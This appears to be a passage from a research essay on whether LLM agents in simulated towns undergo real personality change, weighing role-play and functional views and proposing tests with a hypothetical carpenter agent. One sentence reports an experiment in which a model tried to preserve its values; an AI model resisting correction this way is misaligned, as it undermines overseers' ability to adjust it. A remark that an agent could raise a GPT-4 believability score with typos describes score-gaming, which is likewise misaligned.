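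How far this defence applies depends on the claim. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that an agent can sound like a person without making decisions like one, and that the order in which agents act and what they know at the start can dominate the outcome. Bin Tareaf's results support their caution. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, eight of 11 models matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. This is a bad sign for simulating human development, which depends on how agents behave in later rounds.

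Claims about AI agents themselves are easier to defend, because it doesn't matter that the agents aren't human, and the model, the prompt and the schedule are all parts of the system under study. A researcher can say that such agents change, as long as the researcher specifies the set-up and the change still appears under reasonable variations of it. The controls below would be used in addition to silent and solo comparison groups.

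| Objection | Control | The objection holds if |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions call for change | Delete the instruction, then reverse it | The change disappears or reverses |
| The model recognises the study | Tell some agents that the researchers expect higher extraversion and others that they expect lower | Scores follow the stated expectation |
| The training data supplies the pattern | Set the payoffs so that the familiar pattern no longer pays | Agents follow the pattern anyway |
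| The model knows the questionnaire | Write new items and observe unrelated choices | Only the familiar items show a change |
| The story determines behaviour | Move the agents and their memories to another setting | The change disappears |
| The result depends on formatting | Repeat with several formats and models | The change appears in only some of them |

*The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, as a control. A model trained on nothing written after 1950 cannot recognize the Big Five inventories. If its answers to them shifted after a month in a simulated village, the cause could still be the many novels in its training data in which people change.

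## If the agents are playing roles, can the change still be real?

Yes, events in the simulation can alter how a character behaves for weeks afterwards, even if the LLM agent produces every sentence by continuing a story about that character. But an agent that talks convincingly about having changed may not have. The word "believable" makes this difference easy to miss, because it can describe either an agent that looks lifelike or a claim that the evidence supports.

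### What human ratings measure

Park and colleagues say that believable agents give "an illusion of life", like characters in Disney films, and add in a footnote that this does not imply genuine agency.

To measure believability, the researchers had 100 people each watch a replay of one agent's life in Smallville, with access to everything in its memory. Each person then ranked five answers to each of five interview questions, such as what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. Four of the answers came from versions of the software with different levels of access to memory. The fifth came from a paid online worker who had watched the same replay and answered in the agent's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings.

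| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full software | 29.89 |
| Software without reflections | 26.88 |
| Software without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human worker | 22.95 |
| Software without any of these memories | 21.21 |

If the researchers used TrueSkill's usual settings, the full software would beat the human worker in about 88 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that memory, planning and reflection make an agent's answers more convincing. It doesn't show that the agents were more lifelike than people, because the workers were also playing a role and the researchers meant them only as a basic standard. It also doesn't show whether the agents changed, since all the interviews took place at the end of the two game days.

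A convincing answer can also be false. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but she also said he would make an announcement the next day, although they had never discussed one. Conversely, Mei greeted her own husband so formally that she seemed less lifelike, but a researcher could still have measured a change in her personality.

In *Evolving Agents*, Li and colleagues asked raters to score, from 0 to 5, how closely the agents' growth resembled that of real people. The scores were significantly above 3, which the researchers treat as neutral. However, the researchers had told the raters to pay less attention to how much time had passed, which removed an obvious reason for doubt, because people rarely change much in three days. The human record that the raters ranked last came from a single person who, the researchers suspect, had a stable mood and a rather dull life. Two of the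 four ratings in that ranking, 29.89 and 22.95, also match ratings in Park and colleagues' study to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

*Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) uses GPT-4 instead of human raters to score an agent's activities or conversations from 1 (most like an AI) to 5 (most like a human). The sample answers from GPT-4 mention details of style, such as contractions and small typing errors. An agent could therefore improve its score by making more typing errors, without any change in its personality.

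### The role-play view

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, the best-known account of LLM agents as role-players, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that when a prompt begins by describing a character, the most likely continuation is something that character would say. As the conversation grows, it adds to or overwrites the description, and the role changes too. The model also learns plots from its training data, so an agent in a love triangle may begin to play the rejected lover. On this view, when an agent's personality changes, the character it plays has developed with the story.

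Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it does not settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The person answering thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the guesser gives up and has the model generate its final reply several times, it may name a different object each time. Similarly, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out.

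The researchers note that the model could commit to the object by writing it down in private notes. Agents in a simulated town have such notes. Once an agent's memory contains "I no longer lend to strangers", far fewer characters are consistent with that memory, and the commitment lasts as long as the harness keeps retrieving the line.

The essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) extends the argument to the default assistant that companies train their models to play. Developers described this character in little detail, and the models filled in the rest, partly from what people had written about AI. An agent that drops its persona and returns to the assistant has therefore switched from one character to another. Ko and Geiping connect this idea with the states that models typically end up in when they talk to copies of themselves.

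The role-play view may not fit the trained assistants that most agent societies use. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and said it was unclear how well the view fits models that have. In a reply to *the void*, one reader said that trained assistants seem to have absorbed some character deeply, citing one experiment in which a model tried to preserve its values and another in which changing one kind of behaviour changed many others. If the reader is right, part of an agent's character is in its weights, whatever the prompt contains.

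People play roles too. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) gives the examples of improvised acting and code-switching, in which people change how they speak to suit the company. So the fact that an agent plays a role doesn't show that it has no personality. But the comparison is limited, because a person carries memories and habits from one role to the next, while an agent has only its weights and whatever the harness puts in the prompt.

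### The functional view

The opposing view defines personality by its effect on behavior. If an agent's history lastingly changes its behavior, across topics and even against its instructions, then the system of model plus memory has changed, whatever it is made of. A company can become more cautious after a fraud by rewriting its procedures, without replacing any staff. Similarly, an agent's memory can change how it behaves while its weights stay the same.

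Gürcan and Challenger, writing as designers, take a similar position. They treat long-term coherence as a property of the whole architecture and argue that memory helps give an agent its apparent identity. They warn that without memory, the agent's behaviour may collapse into "episodic improvisation". This is close to Shanahan and colleagues' picture of the improviser, but Gürcan and Challenger think good engineering can prevent it.

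One objection to the functional view is that it counts too much as personality change. If a programmer adds "always ask for a deposit" to an agent's prompt, the agent behaves differently for as long as the line stays there, but few people would say that its personality had developed. Proponents of the functional view can answer by requiring that the change result from what happened to the agent and that it go beyond the behaviour named in any one line of the prompt.

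Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing a part and really acting looks "a little moot" once an agent can affect the world. Someone tricked into sending money is harmed just as much if the agent was only playing a swindler. But the distinction still matters for predicting what an agent will do, because a part that belongs to one story may disappear when the setting changes, whereas a general tendency should not.

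Anthropic's persona selection model of 2026 combines elements of both views. In this account, the language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI system behaves. A simulated character's traits can therefore help cause what the system does.

### When variation is part of a personality

An agent that is friendly at a party and cold in a negotiation might have an unstable personality, or it might be behaving as people do. Psychology's Whole Trait Theory treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert is often quiet, but is outgoing more often than an introvert. A person's average is fairly stable, and the variation around it depends on their goals, beliefs, feelings and who else is present.

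Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, applied the theory to LLM agents. Each agent's prompt set one Big Five trait high or low. In separate conversations with a partner that had no persona, the agent made small talk, argued about a refund, ranked artworks to save from a fire, and comforted its partner. A language model rated the transcripts, and its ratings of high-trait and low-trait agents differed more clearly in the small talk and the artwork task than in the other two conversations. The researchers see this as flexible adaptation.

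Their word counts fit that reading less well. The agreeable agents used 10.3 or 10.4 per cent positive-emotion words in all four conversations, including the argument about the refund, and the disagreeable ones used 4.6 or 4.7 per cent. A friendly person would probably sound less cheerful in a dispute than in small talk. The model that rated the transcripts also had information about which task each one came from, which may have biased its ratings and contributed to the differences between them.

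Whole Trait Theory also doesn't account for every kind of variation. If an agent cooperates less because someone reformatted its persona as a bullet list, the variation has nothing to do with the agent's goals or the company it is in. And to show change under the theory, a researcher has to look at the whole distribution of an agent's behavior.

C is a carpenter whose persona is quick to trust people. C lends its tools to a partner, D, who sells them and denies ever having had them. The table shows how often C trusts a stranger in ten encounters, before the theft and in two possible aftermaths.

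| What the stranger wants | Before | Aftermath 1 | Aftermath 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To borrow tools | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Furniture on credit | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| To hear a secret | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| To be let in from the rain | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The average falls by the same amount in both aftermaths. In aftermath 1, C has learned a rule about tools, whereas in aftermath 2, C has become a little warier in every situation, which is much closer to a trait change.

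### Erasing, copying and contradicting the memory

If C's wariness is general, as in aftermath 2, erasing everything C has stored since the theft would bring back the old C, just as deleting the lines of praise would bring back the old B, the baker. Both views predict this, so the test can't show which is right.

Erasing only the theft is more informative. By then C's memory may also contain twenty refusals and a reflection that C is careful with people it doesn't know. If C stays wary, the change no longer depends on the theft. C's own later conduct sustains it, much as a habit can outlast the reason for it.

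Copying C's memory into E, an agent that has never met D, would probably make E wary too, since swapping memories between agents has had similar effects. E would then be acting on a betrayal it never experienced. Park and colleagues warn that a carefully written conversation might also convince an agent of an event that never occurred. In both cases the tendency would be real, but the history behind it would be false. Supporters of the role-play view would expect this, because the same performer has received the same story. Supporters of the functional view can accept it too, but they have to give up part of the usual idea of personality, that it belongs to one individual and grew out of that individual's life.

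The persona conflicts with the memory from the start, because every prompt still describes C as trusting. If C goes back to lending freely, the persona has more influence than the theft. If C stays wary, the change has persisted despite an instruction repeated in every prompt, as the functional view requires. This wouldn't refute the role-play view, because many stories have trusting characters who get hurt and then trust nobody, and the persona might even make that plot more likely.

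A researcher could test whether an agent is learning from experience or following the familiar plot by changing what happens in the village. Suppose strangers always return what they borrow and only close partners steal. An agent that learned from events would become wary of partners and stay open to strangers, while one that followed the plot would turn strangers away. C might do some of each, so the researcher could also vary how often strangers return what they borrow, to see how closely C's behavior follows what happens to it.

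### Both can be true of the same agent

C's idea that betrayal leads to distrust comes from its training data. The theft explains why C becomes distrustful while a copy that got its tools back does not. C's refusals then make strangers colder, and their coldness goes into C's memory. Although C is role-playing throughout, each step causes the next.

The twenty-questions test can be used to measure this. A researcher could save C just before a stranger asks for tools and generate the reply 100 times. If C lends the tools in 90 of 100 replies before the theft and 30 of 100 after it, the theft has made wary characters more likely and trusting ones less likely, which is a change in the role-play view's own terms. Whole Trait Theory describes how a person's behavior varies between situations, whereas these replies vary within a single moment, which nobody could repeat in a person's life.

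The following tests would show how far such a change deserves to be called a change of personality.

| The change should | Test on C | If C fails |
|---|---|---|
| Appear in conduct | Count the loans, with no questionnaire in the prompt | C only describes itself as wary |
| Last | Test again when the harness no longer retrieves the theft | It was a passing state or a response to one line |
| Be general | Try other kinds of trust and another setting | C learned a narrow rule |
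| Depend on what happened | Compare C with copies whose tools came back | Other events would have had the same effect |
| Withstand the persona | Keep "trusts people readily" in every prompt | The persona outweighs the experience |

A change can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, and whether it withstands the persona should probably count least. A wary shop assistant whose employer insists on trusting customers will usually comply but still be wary. If C's wariness came back as soon as the programmer deleted the line about trust, the persona would only have been hiding it.

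Passing all five tests would not show that C feels betrayed, or feels anything. A spam filter that blocks more mail after a wave of complaints has also undergone a lasting change because of its history, but that is no reason to think it is conscious. Shanahan and colleagues hold that no conscious entity is behind the role-play, but the argument for real change doesn't depend on whether they are right.

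Some of the remaining disagreement is about words, since no experiment can determine whether to say that the character changed, or the system of model plus memory, or only the text. Other disagreements are about facts, including how much character the weights acquired in training and whether an agent's description of itself affects what it does. The reader who replied to *the void* listed three possibilities: behaviour and self-image may influence each other even during a conversation, they may do so only during training, or the self-image may have no real effect. A researcher could help test this by making two copies of C after the theft, then deleting every statement about C's own character from one copy's memory and an equal amount of unrelated text from the other's. If both copies stayed equally wary, C's descriptions of itself would have been a by-product of the change and would not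 have helped sustain it.
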